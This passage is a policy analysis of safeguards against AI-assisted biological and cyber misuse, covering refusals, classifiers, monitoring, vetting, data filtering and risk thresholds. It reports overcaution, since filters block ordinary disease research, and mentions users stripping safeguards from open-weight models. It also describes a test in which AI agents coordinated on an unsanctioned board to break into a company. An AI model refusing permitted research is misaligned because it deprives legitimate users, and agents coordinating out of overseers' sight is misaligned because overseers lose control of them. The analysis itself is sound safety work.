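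The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations. Agents that refused more dangerous tasks also tended to refuse more ordinary research, and were not much better at telling the two apart. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, not from the models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond to words that are common in legitimate work on disease.

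These figures look much worse than BioTIER's, partly because a single refusal can prevent a model from finishing a long task. Suppose a model answers 98 per cent of harmless requests and a task requires 20 of them. If refusals are independent, the model fails to finish about one task in three. The routine tasks were selected to resemble work published in journals, not to be perfectly safe, so refusing some of them could be reasonable.

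A poor classifier can be worse than none. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, the biology software company that ran these tests, also examined Shieldstral, a publicly released classifier. More often than not, Shieldstral rated a harmless request as more dangerous than a dangerous one. No choice of cut-off could make such a classifier accurate, yet a developer who installed it could truthfully claim to have a biological classifier.

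Companies can fix bad safeguards after release if they still control the model. LatchBio found that a later version of Grok 4.6 did significantly better than the first, and better overall than any other model LatchBio had tested on the same benchmark.

### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data reduces the harmful information it can output when other safeguards fail, but much of that material is also useful for medicine. *A Biosecurity Agent* applied three levels of filtering to CORD-19, a collection of research on COVID-19 and related viruses. The mildest level removed 0.46 per cent of the records, the middle one 20.87 per cent and the strictest 70.40 per cent.

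A general training set would lose a much smaller share, since little of it is about viruses. But the strictest filtering would still remove most of the research that a vaccine developer might ask a model about. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the topics in their most dangerous set, which is closer to the mildest level of filtering.

Narrow filtering may leave too much information in the training data. The Forum warns that a model can infer dangerous information from a combination of harmless sources. Filtering is also least effective against a state programme, whose scientists have their own expertise and data. The removal percentages measure how much data filtering discards. A developer would have to test the finished model to find out how much dangerous ability filtering had prevented.

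### Monitoring, trusted access and weight security

Account monitoring covers many exchanges, which gives the developer more chances to detect misuse. If each of 30 requests in a harmful project has an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting a reviewer, the chance of at least one alert is 79 per cent. Monitoring can also replace some refusals. According to the Forum, refusing malicious requests outright may lead attackers to vary their methods and make misuse harder to detect.

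The best evidence that monitoring works is that developers have caught people, as in the five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, but those cases don't show how many others Anthropic missed. Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because even a perfect classifier can't catch misuse in exchanges it doesn't screen, and Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not screen 133 million contractor exchanges. RAND (2026) adds that some warning signs appear only when companies and governments combine their information, which would require systems that no single company can build.

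Trusted access has spread quickly. The Forum still classed identity checks as experimental in July 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vetted users for advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls access control the most consequential safeguard for biological models, because it determines whether a developer can enforce any later safeguards. A specialised model that takes a protein sequence as input cannot detect the user's intent or refuse a request.

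Nobody has published a success rate for vetting that is comparable to BioTIER's refusal rates. A developer can verify an applicant's identity and employer much more easily than their intentions. Colleagues may share credentials, and institutions differ in how closely they supervise research. Vetting should slow a lone individual considerably, but Anthropic has found that state actors of concern routinely evade its access controls.

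How much access controls burden honest users depends on what they could use before. Steph Guerra of RAND points to human genome data, which researchers can already use under managed access that protects privacy. NTI argues that a supervised online service can bring biological tools to more people. That seems plausible for researchers who lack the skill or equipment to run such tools themselves, but a student with no institution may lose access.

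Securing a model's weights protects the other safeguards, since a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or vetting. The success of this security is hard to measure because thefts can go unnoticed. Independent experts can test it by attempting a break-in, but even if they fail, a state with more time and money might succeed.

The benefit of preventing theft is also temporary. Closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, so preventing a theft may deny the thief only a few months' advantage. That delay can still matter a lot if defenders use the time, but each new model needs the same protection.

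### Measures outside the developer's control

DNA-synthesis companies can screen orders and stop dangerous ones even if every safeguard on the AI model has failed. Screening should slow individuals and small groups most, because a state programme may be able to make its own DNA.

The effect of screening orders depends on how many companies do it. The Forum noted in 2025 that the law did not require screening and that some companies didn't screen. Even if nine in ten companies screened their orders, more than one in ten dangerous orders could get through, because customers can choose a company that doesn't screen. Forecasters expected a package of measures that included a legal duty to screen to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but they did not estimate the effect of that duty separately.

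The databases of dangerous sequences also have to keep up with AI. In 2026, scientists showed that AI models can design entirely new viruses (RAND, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, 2026). Those viruses infect only bacteria, but screening based on resemblance to known threats may miss a new design.

In cybersecurity, faster patching serves a similar purpose. The best recent example is Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Mythos. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits this decision with giving them time to identify exposed systems and strengthen critical infrastructure before a wider release. SecureBio calls it "an ad hoc success", because it depended on one company's choice rather than a lasting arrangement. It is also hard to say how many attacks the repairs prevented, since nobody knows what attackers would have done without them.

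### How much do several layers add?

Developers rarely rely on one measure. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) combines training models to handle dual-use requests safely with monitoring, enforcement and security controls. The combined failure rate of two layers is:

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers of safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful attempts, together they miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent and 10 per cent if the same attempts defeat both. Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between, and a developer can measure the combined rate by testing the second layer on the attempts that got past the first. If 100 of 1,000 harmful attempts get past the first layer and 40 of those also get past the second, the combined miss rate is 4 per cent, four times what the developer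 would calculate by assuming independence.

Adding a different kind of layer can be more valuable than adding a more accurate one of the same kind. If the developer adds another classifier that fails on the same 40 attempts, the miss rate stays at 4 per cent, but it falls to 1.2 per cent if DNA-synthesis companies independently catch 70 per cent of those attempts. Refusals, classifiers and much account monitoring may miss the same attempts because they all depend on recognising danger in what a user writes, whereas synthesis screening examines the DNA order.

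Differences in attackers' skill can also make layers fail together. Suppose half of all attempts come from novices, who never get past either of two layers, and half come from professionals, who get past each layer 20 per cent of the time. Each layer then misses 10 per cent of all attempts. If the two layers fail independently for each professional, both miss 4 per cent of professionals' attempts. That is 2 per cent of all attempts, twice the 1 per cent found by multiplying the layers' overall miss rates. A guideline should therefore require a separate estimate for each type of attacker.

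### GovAI's proposals for judging safeguards

Developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* addressed this problem with seven recommendations and an outline of a fuller standard.

The report recommends that developers test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and a false-positive rate on harmless prompts. BioTIER already provides much of this. Separate results matter because an overall refusal rate of 96 per cent can hide a category in which the model answers almost every prompt. The report also recommends disclosing how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.

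Developers may train their models to pass a shared benchmark. SecureBio withheld some BioTIER prompts to detect this. Marshall and colleagues also warn that if all companies use the same approach, they may all have the same blind spot, so the tests need regular revision and a variety of adversarial testers.

GovAI also wants a separate verdict for each major form of deployment. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have the same weights but very different refusal rates and users, so one verdict could not describe both. A model offered through its company's own app and through another company's cloud service would also need separate verdicts. SecureBio already tests models in a form as close as possible to what customers will use. It also asks for a version without safety filters to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

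Another recommendation is to tighten safeguard requirements as uplift grows within a capability tier. OpenAI's High level, for example, covers every model between the High and Critical thresholds. If an unprotected model raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, and safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts to use it, the model adds one success per 100 attempts. If a later model in the same tier raises the rate by 30 points, it adds three with the same safeguards. To keep the figure at one, the developer would have to stop about 97 per cent of attempts. A single standard for the whole tier would not account for this increase in risk.

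The remaining recommendations cover trusted access for scientists and reassessment after new findings. If a developer relaxes a model's refusals for vetted researchers, GovAI recommends adding other oversight to compensate.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for refusals, access controls, monitoring and other measures. An evaluator could then judge whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a particular type of attacker. For example, a public chatbot's safeguards might be adequate against a novice but not against a well-funded group.

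How evaluators combine the results would matter a great deal. If they averaged them, a developer could make up for missing account monitoring with an excellent refusal score. Testing the whole system against each type of attacker would avoid this but would be slower and more expensive. GovAI presents the levels as preliminary and acknowledges that today's evaluations largely omit access controls and monitoring after release.

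### When users can remove the safeguards

In 2026, RAND found that the open-weight models it tested were about as capable as frontier models and had safeguards that users could remove cheaply and easily.

Many open-weight models had weak safeguards to begin with. On BioTIER, the one with the strongest safeguards refused 47.1 per cent of dangerous prompts. SecureBio concludes that the strictest closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download capable models that answer such prompts. This is right about abilities that open-weight models already have, but it goes too far for the newest ones, which so far only closed models have.

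A dangerous test result therefore has to lead to different measures when the model is open-weight. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a hosted model can add safeguards and release the model, but the evaluator of an open-weight model should assume that an attacker has removed the refusals and classifiers. In the layered example, the developer's two safeguards missed 4 per cent of attempts, and synthesis screening reduced this to 1.2 per cent. Without the developer's safeguards, 30 per cent of attempts would get past the screening, 25 times as many.

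Researchers are trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards, but Guerra says it is unclear whether they will succeed. For now, developers of open-weight models have three main options.

A developer can filter harmful knowledge out of the training data. This protection is more durable than refusal training because users can't simply switch off a lack of knowledge, but it isn't permanent. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that people can recover it. A guideline should therefore require tests of the filtered model after further training, rather than accept the filter as proof of safety.

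The developer can also delay publishing the weights and offer the model through its own service in the meantime. This lets it observe how people use the model and gives defenders time to prepare. But the delay is useful only until someone else releases an equally capable open model. If a rival does so after three months, a nine-month delay gives defenders only three extra months. Delay also has drawbacks for researchers, who use open-weight models to study AI and to avoid depending on a company's service.

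The last option is to strengthen defences elsewhere, through synthesis screening, disease surveillance, vaccines and faster patching. In *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) would prioritise physical chokepoints, and argues that broad restrictions on access to frontier models would make society less resilient and less transparent. The case for physical controls is strong for biological attacks, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials and a laboratory. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer.

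Developers can help pay for such defences. The British government is establishing an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, much of it as credits for using their models. But RAND warns that some safeguards will take years to build and test. If open-weight models remain about four months behind closed ones, governments must start work on these safeguards before a closed model crosses a threshold.

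## Where should the threshold lie when the harm is uncertain?

The threshold for a mitigation should lie where the harm it is expected to prevent begins to outweigh its drawbacks. If the possible losses are extreme, a model can cross that threshold even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. Mitigations should therefore generally start earlier for biological abilities than for cyber ones, because a pandemic could do far more damage than a typical cyberattack and restrictions on cyber abilities also hamper defenders. But nobody knows the probabilities well, and different assumptions about the worst case can move the threshold tenfold.

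### The cost-and-loss rule

Let *p* be the yearly probability that someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, and let *L* be the loss if it happens. Without a mitigation, the expected yearly loss is *pL*. A mitigation that costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the expected loss leaves (1 − *r*)*pL*. It is worth adopting if its cost and the remaining loss add up to less than the original loss:

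*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*

This simplifies to *C* < *rpL*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the cut-off, the probability above which the mitigation is worth its cost. *C* includes the developer's expenses and everything that people give up because of the mitigation, such as research that a classifier blocks. The figures in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Invented case | Cost *C* | Share removed *r* | Average loss *L* | Cut-off for *p* |
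|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.125% |
| 10 per cent chance that the loss is 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 109,000 | 0.0115% |
| Mitigation also deprives defenders of benefits | 30 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.375% |

In the basic case, the mitigation is worthwhile if the model adds more than one chance in 800 of a $10 billion catastrophe each year. In the second case, the most likely loss is still $10 billion, but there is a one in ten chance that it is $1 trillion, so the average loss is 0.9 × $10 billion + 0.1 × $1 trillion = $109 billion. An analyst who used the most likely loss instead of the average would set the cut-off about eleven times too high. In the third case, the loss is again $10 billion, but the mitigation costs three times as much, so the cut-off is three times as high as in the basic case.

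Uncertainty about the probability is not enough reason to wait. Suppose an analyst thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.3 per cent. The average, 0.155 per cent, is above the basic cut-off, so the developer should adopt the mitigation even though there is an even chance that it won't be worth the money.

Each mitigation also has its own cut-off. If account monitoring costs $1 million and removes 30 per cent of the expected loss, it is worthwhile above 0.033 per cent, about a quarter of the basic cut-off. This supports frameworks with several levels, because a single cut-off between "safe" and "dangerous" would impose cheap measures too late or expensive ones too early.

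Evaluators still have to convert the cut-off into something they can test. If one serious attempt occurs every 20 years on average, the yearly probability of an attempt is about 5 per cent. The model then reaches the basic cut-off when it raises an attacker's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points (0.125 ÷ 5 = 0.025). If the possible trillion-dollar loss is taken into account, an increase of 0.23 percentage points would be enough.

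Trials can't reliably detect such small effects. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6 per cent of novices succeeded without AI. A new trial would need roughly 1,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 2.5 percentage points from that level. So if the potential losses are severe enough, a model can be dangerous enough to justify safeguards before any affordable trial could show that it helps novices.

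### Sparse data and extreme losses in biology

The worst biological losses are enormous, but their probability has to be estimated from very few events. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. Other experts heavily contested the figures because they depended on so many assumptions.

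Those estimates are not about AI, but they show the kind of range an analyst has to work with, from about 0.008 to 0.18 per cent a year. If an estimate for an AI model had the same range, the basic cut-off of 0.125 per cent would fall inside it, and experts who accepted different ends would reach opposite decisions. The cut-off of 0.0115 per cent would be near the bottom of the range, so people who agree that losses could be extreme may agree to act even if they disagree widely about the probability.

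Recorded misuse does little to narrow the range. Anthropic's five disclosed cases, described above, are evidence that people seek help with research that could support biological weapons. They are relevant to estimating the number of attempts, but not how often an attempt would succeed or how much damage it would do.

Other incidents provide even less direct evidence. In a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, several biosecurity specialists pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack shows that a private group may want mass casualties and have the means to attempt them, but sarin is a chemical and does not spread from person to person. Boko Haram's uses of AI included combat operations and explosive devices, which also don't involve biological weapons. The Berkeley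 paper describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. Some were predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents, but those predictions don't show that anyone could turn the molecules into weapons.

The absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence of safety. If the probability of an attack were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 97 per cent chance of three years without one. Specialists assess the risk very differently. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Financial Times that he expected a sudden jump in AI's biological abilities, and potentially a large bioweapon incident, within a year. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said there was no scientific consensus on the level of risk.

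Irreversibility is another reason for an early threshold. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release, and a vaccine or treatment that arrives a year later does not help those who have already died. A developer can remove a restriction that proves unnecessary, although patients may have lost time if it delayed medical research. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms, which under the rule means setting the cut-off below *C*/(*rL*).

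### Frequent attacks and shared systems in cybersecurity

Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to count, so analysts can use an expected number of attacks instead of the probability of one catastrophe. In an invented example, a mitigation costs $30 million a year and prevents 80 per cent of the attacks that a model would add. If an average attack costs $500,000, the mitigation is worthwhile when the model would add more than 75 attacks a year (30 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5)). Investigators could find out within a year or two whether the number of attacks had risen by hundreds, but they could not check a 0.125 per cent chance of a catastrophe that way.

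The count would be imperfect, since victims hide attacks and investigators often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. But there is far more evidence than in biology. The Berkeley researchers cite studies of underground marketplaces that sell language-model applications for cyberattacks and scams, and research in which code-generating models altered malware so that analysis tools missed it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 700 OpenAI agents, which coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. It shows that AI agents can break into a real company, though it came from a company's own test and so isn't evidence of how many criminals have such a tool.

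Restrictions also tend to have a higher cost in cybersecurity, as in the example with a cut-off of 0.375 per cent, because a blanket restriction would prevent work like OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux. Trusted access can reduce this cost. If vetting lets most defenders keep the model and lowers *C* from 30 to 15, the cut-off falls to about 0.19 per cent, provided the measure still stops 80 per cent of the harm. A developer that can reliably identify defenders should therefore restrict everyone else earlier than one that cannot.

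Patching lowers *L*, because defenders can repair a flaw after the first attacks and limit the damage from later ones. Physical defences are often harder, slower and more expensive to build than software patches. The Berkeley researchers therefore suggest that it may be appropriate to draw a firm line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, where they think a more adaptive approach may make sense.

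This comparison holds for ordinary intrusions but is weaker for attacks on software that many organisations share. Suppose that each of 10,000 companies has a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the attacks are independent, total losses will be close to $100 million in most years. If all the companies depend on the same program and one flaw exposes them together, most years will have no losses, but each year will carry a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but hospitals, insurers and repair teams can cope with 100 separate victims much more easily than with 10,000 on the same day. A simultaneous attack would therefore probably cost more than $1 million per company.

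The average loss from past cyberattacks is a poor guide to the harm that could come from a model that can find flaws in widely used software. The threshold for such a model should be closer to the one for biological risks, at least until the maintainers have had time to patch the flaws. A higher threshold is reasonable for a model that mainly helps criminals write better phishing emails.

### False alarms and missed dangers

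Any test can produce false alarms, where a harmless model scores high enough to trigger safeguards, and missed dangers, where a dangerous model scores too low to trigger them. Lowering the threshold, the score at which safeguards become mandatory, produces more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the same test can need different thresholds in biology and cybersecurity.

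In an invented example, evaluators test 1,000 models. A hundred are dangerous and each adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, while the other 900 add none. The last three columns show the average yearly cost per model, in millions of dollars, for the three cases in the first table. These costs include safeguards and the losses that safeguards would have prevented if applied to the dangerous models that the test missed.

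| Pass mark | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Basic case | Possible extreme loss | Costly safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 of 100 | 500 of 900 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 18.1 |
| 60 | 10 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| 80 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 4.0 | 35.7 | 5.6 |

In the basic case, a mark of 60 is cheapest. The possibility of an extreme loss makes 40 the best choice, even though it puts unnecessary safeguards on more than half of the harmless models. When safeguards cost three times as much, the best mark is 80, at which the test misses 40 of the 100 dangerous models.

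A simpler calculation for a single model gives the same result. In the basic case, safeguards on a dangerous model cost $10 million and prevent an expected loss of $80 million (0.8 × 1 per cent × $10 billion), so they are worth adopting if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. This threshold falls to about 1.1 per cent with the possible extreme loss and rises to 37.5 per cent with the costly safeguards. A framework that required safeguards only when a model was "more likely than not" to be dangerous would set the threshold too high in all three cases.

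Developers can make false alarms less harmful. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's Fable model passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer in those fields. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. Because this hinders the student less than a refusal would, Anthropic can set a lower threshold for redirecting requests than it could for refusing them.

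Evaluators also have to decide how to treat the margin of error in a trial. The Berkeley researchers say evaluators can compare the threshold with either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is 25 percentage points and a trial has 20 people in each group. Seven people succeed with the model and three succeed without it. The average uplift is 20 points, which is below the threshold, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 46. The model passes if evaluators use the average and fails if they use the upper end of the interval.

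The upper end of the interval is the better choice when a missed danger would do much more harm than a false alarm. Using it also gives developers a reason to run larger trials. With about 550 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end would fall just below 25 points. If developers may use the average instead, a small, noisy trial is cheaper and more likely to let a dangerous model through by chance. The Berkeley researchers recommend further work with a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold.

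### The case for explicit risk limits

A regulator could also set the threshold by stating the greatest risk that a developer may impose, instead of weighing costs against losses. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for doing so. A limit in deaths or dollars applies to every kind of risk, whereas separate capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity may accidentally allow very different amounts of expected harm, which leads a developer to spend too much on one and too little on the other. A stated limit also requires the developer to act on its risk estimates. And because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can find cheaper or better ones as the technology changes.

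Many frameworks do not currently state such a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern in biology but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon's framework only 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The assessors could infer a tolerance from the framework's capability thresholds, but Amazon never stated one.

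Other industries have had numerical limits for decades, including the aviation and British nuclear limits described at the start. Nuclear regulators also combine a fixed upper limit with a comparison of costs and benefits. A risk above the limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the limit, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safety measures until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

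The "grossly disproportionate" test is stricter than the cost-and-loss rule. If a regulator required every measure that cost less than ten times the harm it prevented, the basic cut-off would fall from 0.125 to 0.0125 per cent. The factor of ten is only illustrative. Critics say the principle is vague and can stifle innovation. Still, this arrangement would suit AI well, because developers could weigh costs when choosing among safeguards but could not use commercial benefits to justify a risk above the upper limit.

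Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than a calculation of average losses would require. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit is a yearly probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>/*N*<sup>2</sup> for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people. For ten deaths, the limit is one in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, *N* is 100, so the limit is one in a billion. A hundredfold increase in deaths therefore lowers the permitted probability ten-thousandfold, whereas under the cost-and-loss rule a hundredfold increase in the loss would lower the cut-off only a hundredfold.

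For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the Dutch formula would set a probability limit of one in ten trillion a year. No risk model for AI is nearly that precise. In the survey described earlier, the median expert's figures implied that even with mitigations in place, AI that helped non-experts make influenza would add about 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability, which is ten billion times the limit. A regulator who copied the formula would in effect ban any model with such an estimate.

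It also isn't obvious which limit to copy. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference, depending on the industry and country. Regulators have usually set their limits by copying other industries or by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. Few have systematically compared costs with benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need such a comparison because its potential benefits are unlike those of any other industry.

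A limit must also specify what it covers. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, but an AI model may have millions of users in different countries, and several models may contribute to the same attack. A one-year period would fit the business cycle but could leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop. Regulators would probably have to count harm anywhere in the world.

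A limit on one source of risk has to be stricter than a limit on several sources combined. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. Similarly, if society would accept an added yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from all frontier models together, and 20 such models are in use, each model's equal share is 0.005 per cent. A developer that applied the full 0.1 per cent to its own model would use up the other models' shares as well.

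### Berkeley's limits on intolerable risk

The Berkeley researchers offer some of the few proposals for AI with actual numbers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would regard a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it did one of the following:

- It raised the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raised the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
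- It took non-experts at least halfway to the level of human experts, if this was a gain of at least 10 points.

The researchers deliberately set these limits below the level they would consider severely dangerous. They note that Anthropic had used a 25-point gain in accuracy as a "yellow line" and expert-level help for non-experts as a "red line". Their own limits are roughly equivalent to the yellow line. They want some thresholds to apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can get around nearly all safeguards. They consider a margin especially important for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw.

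A limit of 25 points is easy to compare with trial results, but it doesn't account for how many people will try or how often they already succeed. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1 to 20 per cent. The increase is 19 points, so the model passes, even though successful attacks become 20 times as frequent. With one attempt every 20 years, the model would add almost 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, more than seven times the basic cut-off. A model that just reached the 25-point limit would add 1.25 points a year, ten times the cut-off.

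The 25-point limit may therefore be too high for catastrophic biological attacks, despite the margin the researchers meant to leave. It works better as the point where no benefit could justify release than as the trigger for the first safeguards. The researchers say that small gains in capability should lead to closer testing and to investment in mitigations before the gains become substantial. They also warn against treating every detectable gain as intolerable, since this would discourage developers from running sensitive tests.

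The guidelines propose no equivalent number for cyberattacks. Their threshold covers a model with enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and abilities that change attackers' methods faster than defences develop. Several frontier models may already meet the first part, but OpenAI has released one of its Critical models to the public with safeguards. The second part is more useful because it depends on defenders as well as attackers, but evaluators would first have to agree on how to measure how quickly defences develop.

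The Berkeley researchers also call intolerable risks absolute and refuse to weigh benefits against them. This seems to conflict with the cost-and-loss rule. Koessler and colleagues reconcile the two by proposing that regulators always consider benefits when they define a limit, but may rule out considering them again when a developer applies it. Otherwise, a developer could reopen the question of benefits for every profitable model.

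### Unreliable probabilities

The most serious objection to these calculations is that the probabilities are little better than guesses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little such history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. Observation alone would take far too long to provide the missing data, since researchers would need about 2,400 years of records without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly probability of one was below 0.125 per cent.

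Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection, so until estimates improve, they would let risk limits inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a limit could, for example, require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They also suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for one person to bias the overall estimate towards the result they want.

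*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Analysts compare options across many plausible futures and look for an option that performs acceptably in all of them, so they don't have to agree on how likely each future is.

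The table gives an invented example in which classifiers cost $10 million and remove 80 per cent of the expected loss, and classifiers with vetted access cost $60 million and remove 97 per cent. Each entry is the cost of the measure plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars.

| Option | Mild future (*p* = 0.01%, *L* = 10,000) | Middle future (*p* = 0.3%, *L* = 10,000) | Severe future (*p* = 0.3%, *L* = 1,000,000) |
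|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Classifiers | 10 | 16 | 610 |
| Classifiers and vetted access | 60 | 61 | 150 |

Vetted access is the most expensive option in the first two futures, but in any future it is at most about $59 million worse than the best option. Classifiers alone could be $460 million worse, and having no safeguards could be $2,850 million worse. A cautious developer could therefore choose vetted access without estimating how likely the severe future is.

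The method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the futures. If the developer left out the severe one, classifiers alone would look best. But outsiders could notice a missing scenario more easily than an entry of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.3. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the suitability of such methods for frontier AI is largely untested.

A developer who declines to estimate the probability of harm still makes an implicit assumption about it. In the basic case, releasing a model without safeguards means acting as if the yearly probability were below one in 800.

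### Domination by extreme scenarios

Another objection is that the rule gives too much influence to whoever imagines the worst disaster. In the second case in the first table, the one-in-ten chance of a trillion-dollar loss accounts for 92 per cent of the average loss. Suppose an analyst adds a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. The average loss nearly doubles to about $209 billion, and the cut-off falls from 0.0115 to 0.006 per cent. No experiment could distinguish a 0.1 per cent chance of such a loss from a 0.01 per cent chance, yet the cut-off depends heavily on which one the analyst chooses.

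Ignoring extreme losses would be a mistake, since they are the main reason for concern about biology. A better response is to ask what the mitigation would do in the extreme scenario. The examples so far assume that it removes 80 per cent of every loss. But the worst attacks may come from well-funded groups that can steal a model or train their own. If the mitigation removes 80 per cent of the risk of ordinary losses and only 10 per cent of the risk of trillion-dollar ones, the average loss it prevents is:

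0.9 × 10,000 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 17,200

The cut-off is then 10/17,200, or 0.058 per cent, five times as high as before. The possibility of an extreme loss is still a reason to act earlier than in the basic case, but a stronger reason to adopt measures that would work against the most capable attackers, such as model-weight security and disease surveillance.

Analysts should also consider the extreme harms that a restriction could cause. A model that speeds up vaccine development could prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one, so a restriction that blocked this work would have a small chance of doing great harm. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the information that helps someone create a bioweapon also helps others create an antidote or a vaccine. If analysts include unlikely disasters in *L* but only everyday inconvenience in *C*, they will set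 the cut-off too low. Vetted access for vaccine researchers reduces this problem because it preserves much of the benefit.

A guideline can guard against arbitrary scenarios by requiring a full risk model for each one. It could also require the developer to publish the threshold calculated with and without the most extreme scenario. If the decision is the same either way, nobody needs to settle how likely that scenario is.

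### Who decides what is acceptable?

Companies that choose the limit themselves have an incentive to set it too high, because they would pay for most safeguards but for only a small part of a catastrophe. Suppose that a developer bears the whole $10 million cost of a safeguard and expects to pay, through lawsuits and lost business, for 5 per cent of a $10 billion loss. Even if its estimates were honest, the company would find the safeguard worthwhile only when the probability of the loss was above 2.5 per cent, which is 20 times the cut-off for society.

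Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits, since much of the harm would fall on people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers. In a survey of experts cited by the Berkeley researchers, between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk, though the lower end of that range falls short of a consensus. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to obey the limits, prefers a discussion among everyone involved in developing and using AI.

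Regulators may know about terrorist groups and weaknesses in national defences from intelligence reports, but they know less than developers about what a new model can do. Their decisions also affect people who had no say in choosing the regulators. A pandemic that began with a model approved in one country could spread to all the others, and the Berkeley researchers note that infrastructure damage a rich country could cope with might be catastrophic for a poor one. The researchers recommend involving a wide range of people, including experts from outside AI.

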